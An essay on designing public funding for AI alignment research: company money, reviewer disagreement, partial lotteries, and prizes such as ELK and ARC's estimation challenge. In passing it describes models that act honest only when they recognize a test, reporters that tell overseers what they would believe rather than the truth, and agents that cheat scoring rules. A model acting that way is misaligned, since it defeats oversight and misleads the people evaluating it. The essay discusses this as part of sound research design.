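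Some may find private money. Resolution, an alignment research organization, has a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving and plans to pass a small part on to outside researchers, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. But a government shouldn't count on private funders to support its applicants. It would do better to announce two smaller rounds at the start, with the money for both already approved. With £27 million, AISI could have funded 40 projects in the first round and kept £9 million for 20 more in the second.

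### Money from AI companies

OpenAI paid for about a fifth of the £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) also belong to the coalition. All four sell AI products or access to them, so they have an interest in what the research finds. They could influence the research through the choice of projects, the conditions on publishing, or the fund's general direction.

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not influence the selection process and only lets AISI fund more of the projects that experts have already vetted. This is easier to believe because AISI had read the applications before it announced OpenAI's grant. A government could deliberately follow the same order by ranking proposals before it invites companies to contribute.

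The coalition's general rules give funders more discretion. UK AISI's *How to apply* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria", and funders other than AISI can set their own grant terms. Limits on publication vary by funder, and AISI tells applicants to check with the funder before they release results. OpenAI's assurance does not cover the other companies in the coalition, which have included Anthropic and AWS since the launch. No public evidence suggests that a company has used the general rules to block a project or a paper.

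The fund's general direction is harder to protect. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to support conceptual and theoretical work that might not fit any one company's plans. This research is useful and companies have little reason to do it themselves, but it is also unlikely to embarrass them. Officials who hope a developer will contribute again would find it more awkward to fund a team that wants to show that developer's safety claims are wrong. They can guess what the company would prefer even if nobody there objects. Research that challenges developers' safety claims should therefore get only public money.

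Some of the fund's advisers also have ties to developers or applicants. UK AISI says its expert advisers will guide the "direction and research focus" of the project. One of them, Zico Kolter, has chaired OpenAI's safety committee, another works at Google DeepMind, and a third is Bengio, whose organization won a grant. AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, but its published guidance doesn't cover cases where an adviser's own organization applies. Banning such applications would exclude some of the best groups in a small field. Publishing which advisers stepped aside from which decisions would be enough.

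Taking companies' money still seems right. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million paid for about 12 projects that might otherwise have gone unfunded. The arrangement is safer if companies pay into a common pool, don't score proposals and can't delay papers, except briefly to allow time to fix a dangerous security flaw. The government should also settle who can use the results. Grantees own their inventions but must give the Alignment Project a free license that it can pass on, and the guidance doesn't specify whether member companies get it. Since the public benefits most if every developer adopts a good safety method, any license for members should be open to their competitors on the same terms.

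### An earlier American call

In 2023, the National Science Foundation ran an open call for AI safety research called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It offered up to $20 million, part of it from the private funder Open Philanthropy, now named Coefficient Giving. The call was broad, but NSF asked for rigorous evidence of safety, from experiments or mathematical proof, and for safety in the whole system rather than in one component. It also excluded work that would make systems safer mainly by improving their ordinary performance. This exclusion is a simple way to guard against researchers relabelling other work as safety research, because almost any improvement to an AI model makes it safer in some sense.

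NSF announced a first set of awards worth $10.9 million that October, and the solicitation had a second deadline in January 2024. No third competition under that name seems to have followed. The awards funded theory on the safety of generative AI, but also work on subjects such as power systems that use machine learning. Much of the program drew on control engineering and formal verification, older fields with their own well-developed ideas of safety.

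This is good research, and some of it may help with alignment. Proving that a controller will keep a power grid stable requires stating what safe behavior is and showing that the system stays within it. Overseeing a system more capable than its overseer is difficult because people often can't do either. NSF asked for safety research and got it from the researchers who were already best at it. AISI's agenda steers applicants only lightly, but it is more specific about the alignment problem, and that specificity probably matters more than the size of the fund.

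### Funding people instead of projects

Both calls asked researchers to describe a project in advance. In a young field, a good researcher may discover after three months that the project's question was badly posed, and should then work on something else. A funder can allow for this by choosing researchers and letting them decide what to study.

The best-known evidence comes from biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American foundation, appoints scientists without tying them to a project. In the period the main study covers, appointments lasted five years (now seven), the first review was fairly lenient, and scientists who failed a review had time to wind down their work. Most of their peers depended on NIH grants, which usually lasted three to five years, paid for specified projects and were harder to renew after a failure. In that study, *Incentives and Creativity* (2011),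 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They weighted the comparison group so that its members' earlier records resembled the investigators'.

Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and his colleagues take this as a sign that the investigators took more risks, but people who publish 39% more papers will normally publish more poorly cited ones too. The near-doubling of the most-cited papers is more persuasive.

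The study has two larger limits. Hughes selectors may have noticed promise that doesn't show up in a publication record, in which case some of the difference comes from whom they chose rather than how they funded them. The institute also gave its investigators more money, time, freedom and prestige at once, so the study can't separate the effect of freedom from the rest.

Choosing people is also harder in alignment. The institute could pick biologists with years of results in a field with agreed standards, while many promising alignment researchers have only a few papers, and their colleagues disagree about whether those papers matter. A researcher with poor research judgment could spend all five years of freedom on useless work.

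AISI could avoid this problem by choosing from the Alignment Project's existing grantees. Its sponsors typically hold monthly calls with the grantees, so they can see who drops bad ideas rather than defending them. After a year, AISI could choose five of the 60 and give each £400,000 a year for five years. That would cost £10 million, about as much as 22 more projects. Grantees should keep the money if they move to another university, which under AISI's current rules ends the funding agreement.

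### How open calls go wrong

Researchers respond to a new fund by describing their existing work in its terms. Few are being dishonest, since most people can find some connection between their subject and AI safety. The Stanford project on training shows why it is hard to tell relabelled work from alignment research. Two physicists had already developed the method, and more predictable training would be useful to anyone who builds AI models, so a skeptic could call the project relabelled physics. But Silverstein and Ganguli also plan to test whether the method can steer a model toward aligned solutions, which is clearly an alignment question. A funder can ask every applicant which experiment they would drop if an ordinary machine-learning grant were paying. If there is one, the funder can make it an early milestone, so that the team doesn't leave it until the money has run out. Otherwise,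 the proposal should go to the ordinary funder.

Funders themselves cause applicants to write cautious proposals. Applications to the Alignment Project had to pass on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity. If a proposal has an independent 80% chance of passing on each of the five, it has a 33% chance of passing on all of them. If it is so unusual that its chance on feasibility drops to 40%, its overall chance falls to 16%. Applicants can roughly work this out, and will propose something they are sure they can finish. AISI could set aside £3 million for grants of £50,000 that don't have to pass on feasibility. That would fund 60 small attempts, as many projects as the whole first round, and each failure would lose no more than £50,000.

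Reviewers from older fields tend to reward what their own field values. A learning theorist can tell whether a theorem is difficult and new, and a psychologist can tell whether an experiment is well designed, but they may not know whether the result would matter for a model that is trying to deceive its overseers. An alignment researcher can judge that better but may not be able to check the proof. The funder should therefore have specialists decide only whether the work is sound, and have alignment researchers from more than one school of thought decide whether it would matter if it succeeded.

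## Choosing among proposals: expert review and lotteries

Even reviewers with the right expertise often disagree about the same proposal. A funder can add more reviewers, let one of them overrule the rest, or draw lots among proposals the panel can't rank. The best choice depends on how much the scores reflect the proposals rather than the reviewers.

### How far reviewers agree

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, copied the NIH's review process and collected ratings from 43 reviewers on 25 real applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. Part of the problem is how reviewers turn criticisms into scores. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good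 from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

This is weaker evidence against expert review than it sounds, because the NIH had funded all 25 applications, some immediately and others after revision, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* points out, and telling excellent proposals from good ones is harder than telling good from bad. But agreement was also low in another experiment, in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH applications, half of them unfunded.

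Panel meetings bring reviewers on the same panel closer together, but they don't make different panels agree. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

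Reviewers agree more at some funders. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65, meaning that 50% to 65% of the variation in scores came from differences between applications. Only 3% of the disagreement came from reviewers who were always harsh or always generous, so correcting for this would help little. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers of proposals for a group of European Union research grants.

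The evidence closest to alignment research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2014 its organizers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits that experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger repeat.

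| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two complete reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

Being more selective would have made the decisions more arbitrary. If each 2021 committee had accepted only the 3% of papers it selected for talks and other special attention, the other committee would have left out 89% of them. The Alignment Project funded about 7.5% of its applicants, and its reviewers had to judge proposed research, which is probably harder than judging a finished paper.

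Reviewers are better at spotting weak proposals than at identifying the best ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for weaker applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the best ones. The gap is partly because the range of fundable scores was narrower. Still, a funder can trust a panel's rejections of poor proposals more than its ranking of good ones.

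### Whether scores predict results

Agreement limits how accurate a panel can be. If two independent panels' average scores have a correlation of ρ, and each panel's errors are unrelated to the proposals' true value, then:

accuracy of either panel ≤ √ρ

The two NeurIPS committees' final scores in 2021 had a correlation of 0.59, so their accuracy could be at most 0.77. It could be far lower, because committees can make the same mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by counting the references, and so agree with each other but choose badly.

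Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the papers. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, and the most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

Grant scores have a better record of predicting results. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants in the same field and year whose applicants had similar publication records, previous grants and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 19% fewer papers in the top 1% by citations. The reviewers had therefore noticed something about the proposals that the applicants' records did not show. The relationship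 was strongest among the best-scored grants and the most-cited papers, which counts against the idea that panels always miss exceptional work.

Lab Manager's *Peer review system for awarding NIH grants is flawed* reported that a second team reanalyzed 102,740 of these grants and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Among applications in the top 20 percentiles, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity, a correlation of about 0.1.

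Both results can be true because grants vary so much in what they produce (the median grant had 116 citations and the mean was 291). Better-scored grants can do better on average even though scores are little help in predicting which of two grants ranked next to each other will do better. Li and Agha also had outcomes only for funded grants, so their data can't show how many good proposals the NIH turned down. Scores probably predict less in alignment, because the field is younger and reviewers have fewer past results to judge a proposal against.

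### How a partial lottery works

Partial randomization keeps the reviewers but stops relying on them where their scores can't separate proposals:

1. The funder announces in advance that it may draw lots, and how.
2. Reviewers score the proposals independently.
3. The funder awards grants to the proposals that are clearly above the funding line and rejects those clearly below it.
4. It draws lots among the proposals in between until the money runs out.

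At its last step, the Alignment Project had 101 shortlisted proposals and money for 60. With a lottery, it could have funded the top 40, rejected the bottom 20, and drawn 20 winners from the middle 41. Each of those 41 would have had a 49% chance of being funded.

Under the selection formula, this would lower the average value of funded proposals by about 0.05σ compared with funding the top 60 if the reviewers' accuracy is 0.5, and by about 0.02σ if it is 0.2. The loss is small because two-thirds of the winners are the same, and the rest come from the part of the ranking where scores differ least.

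The funder should draw lots to put all 41 proposals in random order, instead of drawing only 20 winners. If a team withdraws or a company adds money later, as OpenAI did, the funder can then support the next proposal on the list without another meeting. An official who wants to avoid 20 winners from the same discipline could divide the 41 into theory and experiments beforehand and draw ten from each.

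### Setting the width of the band

The middle group of 41 shouldn't be a guess. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, show how to work it out from the scores. They treat each score as the sum of four parts:

score = overall average + proposal's true quality + reviewer's strictness + random error

A statistical model then estimates a range of plausible values for each proposal's true quality. From these ranges, the funder calculates the chance that any proposal is better than any other, and adds up the chances to get an expected rank:

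expected rank of A = 1 + the sum, over all other proposals, of the chance that each is at least as good as A

If proposal A has two competitors, one with a 40% chance of matching or beating it and the other with a 10% chance, A's expected rank is 1.5. The funder puts a provisional line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. It then calculates each proposal's 50% credible interval, a range with a 50% chance of containing the proposal's true rank. Proposals whose interval includes the line go into the lottery.

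Heyard and colleagues tried this on applications that the foundation's fellowship panels discussed in 2020:

| Panel | Discussed | Fund | Draw | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 | 5 | 2 of 4 | 5 |
| Science and engineering | 18 | 4 | 2 of 4 | 10 |
| Social sciences | 18 | 7 | None | 11 |

The biology and humanities panels didn't need a lottery either. The lottery groups are small partly because Heyard and colleagues chose a 50% interval, which they call a "political choice" to limit a controversial procedure. A 95% interval would send many more proposals to the draw. These panels also had 14 to 29 members, far more reviewers than an alignment funder is likely to find for each proposal.

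A simpler version shows what this means for the 101 proposals. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and ρ is the reliability of a proposal's average score. With a 50% interval, a proposal enters the lottery if its average is within this many standard deviations of the funding line:

0.67 × √((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

| Reliability (ρ) | Fund | Draw | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 46 | 14 of 26 | 29 |
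| 0.6 | 38 | 22 of 41 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 38 of 69 | 10 |

So a middle group of 41 makes sense if reliability is about 0.6, close to the NeurIPS figure and within the Norwegian range.

Adding reviewers would shrink the lottery group, but slowly. Hesselberg and colleagues report that a single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. At that level, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.51, and the average of six has 0.68. Going from three reviewers per proposal to six would cut the lottery group from about 49 proposals to 35, but would require 303 extra reviews. That is a lot of work to move 14 proposals out of a lottery in a field with a few hundred full-time researchers.

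A funder that doesn't know how reliable its reviews are can measure this by having two separate groups of reviewers assess the same 20 proposals. The estimate will be rough with so few proposals, but it is better than using one from biology.

### What happened when funders drew lots

Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery in one of its schemes to choose among applications that pass screening by reviewers. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a survey in which applicants favored the lottery by roughly two to one. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has also used a lottery to fund unconventional ideas. When the Swiss foundation introduced its own, applicants did not react either way, according to Heyard and colleagues.

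In 2022 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began awarding grants of up to £10,000 by lottery among all applications that met a quality threshold. About 60% met it in each round. The number of applicants rose by about 70%, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%.

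The lottery seems to have changed who applied more than it changed how applicants fared. The share of awards was two percentage points below the share of applications both before and after the change. A random draw can't favor anyone, so any remaining gap that isn't due to chance must come from the quality threshold, which people still judge. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and other things may have changed in those years.

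The academy's chief executive said in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that rejected applicants seem to accept the result more readily. That is plausible, since losing a draw doesn't mean the proposal was weak. The academy has extended the trial to 2028 because three years was too short to judge the quality of the research. Nearly all of these figures come from the academy, although two outside academics are working with it on the analysis.

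The British Academy continued the lottery in 2025–26, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2026* (2026), and made 244 awards worth £2.2 million from over 1,200 applications. If 60% of applications again met the threshold, each of these had about a one in three chance of an award.

### The time that applicants lose

An easier application process can still waste time if it attracts many more applicants. If each of the 1,200 applicants spent two days on the form, and a day of their time was worth £250, they spent £600,000 worth of time competing for £2.2 million.

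Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom (2019) modeled funding competitions in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*. In their model, each researcher keeps improving a proposal as long as the better chance of winning justifies the extra work. The proposals help the funder identify better ideas, but the time spent on them produces no research. They found that when a funder can support only a few proposals, the wasted effort may be worth about as much as the research the program funds. A partial lottery reduces this waste because a proposal only has to be good enough to enter the draw, so extra polishing helps less.

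Applicants may not behave this way. Most respondents to the New Zealand survey said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications.

An alignment fund would probably save applicants more time by asking for short forms first than by using a lottery. Suppose a short form takes three days and a full proposal takes 20. The Alignment Project's 800 short forms and 101 full proposals would then have taken about 20 working years, compared with 73 if all 800 teams had written full proposals. A lottery at the last step that cut each full proposal from 20 days to 15 would save a little over two years.

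### Whether a lottery suits alignment

A lottery suits alignment research because reviewers from different schools of thought disagree about which problems matter, and the results that might settle the dispute are years away. A lottery also gives every proposal in the middle group the same odds, whatever its school, whereas a panel with a majority from one school can pass over the others in every round.

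The case for a lottery is much weaker at the first step. Drawing the shortlist of 101 at random from all 800 applications would lower the expected quality of each proposal by about 0.33σ even if the readers' accuracy is only 0.2, compared with 0.02σ for the lottery at the last step. Readers can recognize a confused or relabelled proposal, so a funder should use their judgment to choose the shortlist.

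A lottery also can't help a proposal that never reaches the draw, for instance because one hostile reviewer pulled down its average score. The funder could require at least two reviewers to find a proposal unsound before rejecting it outright, and could ensure that a low score for importance never drops a proposal below the middle group, which enters the draw.

The strongest reason to hesitate about a lottery is that a reviewer may be able to tell that a proposal in the middle group is exceptional. The lottery would give that proposal a 49% chance of funding when it should have had 100%. The selection formula measures only averages, so it doesn't capture this loss, which would be large if the value of research is heavy-tailed.

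### Letting one reviewer overrule the rest

A champion rule, also called a golden ticket, lets a reviewer guarantee funding for one proposal whatever the other reviewers think. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one of its programs a golden ticket since 2017, and NSF has proposed trials. Reviewers would often have a rejected proposal they could save this way. In one set of Swiss applications, 22% of the unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line.

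Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, another machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2024. The test compared ways of choosing a fixed number of extra papers, equal to 10% of those accepted each year, and looked at how often other researchers cited them within two years:

| Rule for choosing the extra papers | Citation percentile compared with a lottery |
|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 |
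| Highest single score | +5.6 |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | +1.9 (could be chance) |
| One reviewer much keener than the rest | −1.1 (could be chance) |

Picking rejected papers that a single reviewer was enthusiastic about worked no better than a lottery, and picking those with the next-highest average scores beat it by almost eight percentile points. This is also some evidence against lotteries, since the average score clearly contained useful information about rejected papers. But Wang's lottery drew from all rejected papers, including very weak ones. The average score would have less of an advantage over a lottery limited to proposals close to the funding line.

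The test can't settle the case for champions. No reviewer used a ticket. Wang inferred support from the scores, and a reviewer with only one ticket might save it for a paper whose merits the scores don't capture. Wang also could not find citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers. Finally, the analysis compares average citations, while the argument for champions is about rare, exceptional results.

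Champions can be wrong most of the time and still do better than a lottery. Suppose two of the 41 proposals in the middle group are exceptional. On average, five random picks will find 0.24 of them, while five champions who are each right one time in ten will find 0.5, about twice as many. If the champions are right only one time in 50, they will do worse than the lottery.

Nobody knows which kind of champion alignment reviewers would be, but a funder can test this with a few of its grants. It could award 40 of the 60 grants to the top-ranked proposals, 15 by lottery and five to proposals chosen by champions. Each champion would write a page explaining the choice before the work starts, and could not pick a colleague or a former student. Five projects a round are too few to judge the champions quickly, but over several rounds, comparing their explanations with the results could help the funder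 identify the reviewers with good taste.

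## Designing a prize that produces useful research

Funders who rely on reviewers, lotteries or champions choose research before anyone has done it. A prize lets them pay only for work that has succeeded, so officials use most of their judgment when writing the rules. They have to decide in advance whether to set a target or hold a contest, how to judge entries, how much to pay and when, who covers the entrants' costs, and who owns what the entrants produce.

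### Targets and contests

A target prize goes to whoever first reaches a stated goal, and a contest prize goes to whoever does best by a deadline. With a target prize, the government avoids paying for poor work, but good work that falls short earns nothing, and in a young field nobody knows how hard a goal will be. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered a competition to build AI systems that solve reasoning puzzles, but the best team scored only 24% and nobody won the grand prize. (The organizers are not the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that also runs prizes.)

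The organizers also offered prizes that didn't depend on reaching the target. According to ARC Prize, the five best teams won between $5,000 and $25,000 each, and the best paper won $50,000. In 2026, the last year for this set of puzzles, the goal is 85%, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* promises the grand prize to the top score even if no one reaches the goal. An alignment funder could copy this by offering modest contest prizes, a bonus for reaching a target, and a date after which the bonus goes to the best entry, since the money could otherwise go unspent for years.

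### What a team can afford to spend

A team that cares only about its average return will enter if:

chance of winning × prize ≥ cost of entering

A team with a 5% chance of winning $1 million can justify spending at most $50,000 on its entry, which pays two researchers earning $150,000 a year each for two months. Most small teams will spend much less, because 95% of the time they lose whatever they spend. If a team has $200,000 in savings and values each doubling of its wealth equally, it can justify at most about $18,000.

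A bigger prize may not help, because it also attracts more competitors. If $1 million draws 20 equal teams and $2 million draws 40, each team's chance of winning falls from 5% to 2.5%, and each can still justify spending only $50,000. Many teams will also spend that money on the same early steps. *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) suggests smaller prizes for partial results, and even for promising failures, provided the team shares what it found.

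Large projects therefore need payments along the way. The funder can start with many teams, pay the best ones to continue, and save only part of the money for the final prize. It can also lend teams equipment or give them computing power, which helps good researchers who have no savings.

### A goal that everyone can check

DARPA's races for driverless vehicles are the best-known modern example of a prize with a clear goal. No vehicle finished the desert course in 2004, so DARPA did not award the prize. It ran the race again in 2005, and a Stanford team won. The goal suited a prize because anyone could see whether a vehicle had crossed the finish line.

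DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, is closer to AI safety. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, describes how teams built systems that use language models to find and fix security flaws in real C and Java software. The organizers planted flaws in the software, so they knew where those flaws were. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, teams scored points for finding flaws, proving that they existed and patching them, and the rules prohibited human help during the contest. Requiring proof was sensible, because otherwise a system could have reported every suspicious line.

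| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 | 54 of 70 |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 | 43 |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

These counts come from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Elsewhere, DARPA reports that the systems found 86% of the planted flaws in the final, which is 54 out of 63, so the share was either 77% or 86%. Both figures are far above the semifinal's 37%, though the two rounds used different software and the language models improved during the year. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* adds that the teams supplied 11 patches for the real flaws.

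DARPA paid most of the prize money before the final. DARPA (2024) put total prizes at $29.5 million. The final's three prizes, of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, made up $8.5 million of that, leaving $21 million for earlier stages. If the seven finalists had equal chances, each could also expect about $1.2 million on average from the final, enough to justify a year's work by several people. According to Axios, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave participants more than $1 million in credits for their models.

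DARPA advertises a cost of about $152 per successful task, which covers only the $359,000 spent on computing and model use during the final. The finished tools are therefore cheap to run, but the figure leaves out the prize money, which was about 80 times the $359,000.

Finalists had to agree to release their systems to the public. DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million to help put the tools into use, as Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) reports. This is less than 5% of the prize money, and it may be too little. Software maintainers need someone to connect a new tool to their systems and fix it when it breaks, and a team that has collected its prize has little reason to do that for years.

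### Whether the prize causes the work

Some of this progress would have happened without a prize, since the AI companies were already improving their models. The best historical evidence that prizes cause innovation comes from Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), who studied a century of competitions held by the Royal Agricultural Society of England. They found that prizes drew in more competitors and improved the quality of patents at the time, and that medals had a larger effect than money. The society sometimes rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule, so the effect of prizes wasn't just a result of offering them for technologies that were already popular.

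Murray and colleagues (2012) are more cautious about large modern prizes. They followed an X Prize for efficient cars and found that defining the goal and governing the contest were much harder than economic theory suggests. A claim about alignment is also harder to test than a farm machine. The finding about medals probably still applies to alignment research, because many alignment researchers earn enough that a $10,000 prize matters less to them than respected judges and a public result.

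### What alignment prizes have found

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report information it has even when people can't check it. In the center's example, a thief steals a diamond and tampers with the camera that guards it, so the video still shows the diamond in place. A model that predicts what will happen next has the information that the diamond is gone in its internal state. Researchers train a second model, the reporter, to answer questions using that internal state. The reporter might learn to answer truthfully, or it might learn to say what a person watching the video would believe. People can't tell which it has learned by grading its answers if the video has fooled them.

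Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for any strategy that survived every known counterexample, even if it did not solve the problem. The judges therefore had to think of a new way for the strategy to fail. A strategy that the center had not considered could win $50,000 if it looked promising enough or if breaking it required a new idea.

One winning strategy was to penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the first model's internal state barely changes. For example, a thief might put a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames and nobody watching sees it. A truthful reporter gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while one that imitates a human viewer switches from "stolen" to "safe". The judges' counterexample was that the internal state might work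 like sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists only Sam Marks as a winner for this approach, with a prize of $20,000.

The center received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, but nobody won $50,000. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* says that some tricks and counterexamples were new to the organizers, but that most proposals explored approaches they had already considered. It also acknowledges "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

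One of the prize's main aims was to teach people the problem, and it probably did that better than it produced new ideas. Jacob Hilton, who shared a $5,000 award, was working at the center by 2026. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes how another research group took up the problem. But good researchers might have worked on it without the prize. The center also paid $5,000 for an existing proposal by David Dalrymple, who later started ARIA's Safeguarded AI, and it would be wrong to credit the prize with discovering him.

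The AI Alignment Awards of 2023 had a similar result. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* advertised up to $100,000 for progress on two problems. One was AI systems that stay capable in new situations but pursue the wrong goal, and the other was how to build systems that don't resist being shut down. The contests drew 118 entries, and seven won between $5,000 and $16,000, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards research contest*. Thane Ruthenis, who won $11,000, had already won an ELK prize, so the awards did not always find new people.

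The small average payout per entry helps explain these results. The ELK prize paid about $1,400 per proposal on average, and the AI Alignment Awards paid less than $1,000. For most people, that justifies only a few days of thought, so neither contest was likely to produce a research program.

A prize can also reward research that already exists. Ten entries competed for $20,000 in the fourth round of an earlier AI Alignment Prize, which covered late 2018 (Slepnev, *Announcement*). One of the two first prizes went to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for *Embedded Agency*, a series about agents that are part of the world they reason about. The prize recognized their work but probably didn't cause it, since two researchers wouldn't write a long series for a share of $7,500.

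### When the score rises without progress on alignment

All of these contests relied on expert judges, who are scarce and inconsistent. An automatic score would solve that problem, but entrants can score well on a measurable proxy for alignment without making an AI system aligned.

Suppose a government offers a prize for the model that gives the most honest answers on a hidden test. One team raises its model's honesty from 80% to 90% in all situations. A second team's model learns to recognize the test and answers honestly 99% of the time there, but still only 80% of the time elsewhere. The second team wins, and writing new questions in the same style doesn't help, because its model recognizes the style.

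The Alignment Research Center had a milder version of this problem in 2026, when it ran its first large contest with an automatic score. The center wants to predict what a model would do in rare situations without having to run it in all of them, since a capable model might recognize a test and behave well. As a first step, it asked entrants to estimate the average output of small neural networks whose weights were random. Entrants could see all the weights but had a limited amount of computation. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, scores each network like this (lower is better):

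score = mean squared error × the larger of 0.5 and the share of the compute budget used

The floor of 0.5 stops entrants from winning with a method that uses very little compute but is inaccurate. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the organizers strongly expected the best methods to calculate the answer from the weights. But the leading methods in the first phase mostly ran the network on cleverly chosen inputs and averaged the results. These methods improve the estimates but don't bring the center much closer to predicting behavior that a model hides from such tests.

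For the second phase, the center made the networks four times wider and half as deep, to give methods based on the weights a better chance. The new rules also banned any computation that the official counter could not measure, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In the first phase, entrants could do such computation if they accepted a penalty for the time it took, and several had studied how the penalty worked. When the organizers found a gap in the counting, they preferred to fix it for everyone and disqualify only people who had deliberately bypassed the counter, according to *Will the private re-evaluation verify instrumented share?*. This was a good approach because it gives entrants a reason to report loopholes.

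The automatic score also discouraged sharing. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, cites an entrant who checked 1,405 submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without a public explanation. The top teams had published nothing. The Alignment Research Center does offer separate prizes for ideas, of $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, it awards them at its discretion to the methods that most improve its understanding. But first prize for the best score in the second phase is $50,000, so a leading team still has good reason to withhold its methods until the end. If the funder mostly wants ideas, the idea prize should be the larger one, as it was at ARC Prize.

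A few rules make automatic scores harder to exploit:

- Collect the test after entries close. Konwinski (2025), in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*, did this for a contest in which AI models write software, so that none of the 616 teams could train on the answers. AIcrowd similarly runs each final entry on new networks.
- Combine scores so that an entrant can't sacrifice one goal for another. Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) asked teams to remove hidden triggers from models, and took the geometric mean of usefulness and removal. A team that removes every trigger but leaves a model with only 4% usefulness scores 20, where an ordinary average would give it 52.
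- Require an explanation before paying. The organizers of *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) planned to review entrants' technical reports as well as their results.

These rules stop memorization and crude tricks, but they would not catch a model that recognizes when it is being tested for honesty. The funder still needs evidence that the score measures what it cares about.

AI agents can help find loopholes before the contest opens, since they are cheap to run and, as Chen and colleagues found, sometimes cheat. An official could have agents attempt the task under a draft scoring rule for a week, then read the highest-scoring attempts. If the agents make large improvements without cheating, the official may not need the prize, because running the agents will cost less for the same work.

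### Paying for counterexamples and proofs

It's often easier to show that a method fails than that it is safe. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022–2023 made use of this by asking for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Entrants submitted a set of examples, results from several sizes of GPT-3, and an argument for why the task mattered. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes awards of up to $100,000 and two rounds, which let people improve their entries after feedback. The organizers ran the first-round tasks on several families of models, which made it harder to win with a quirk of one model.

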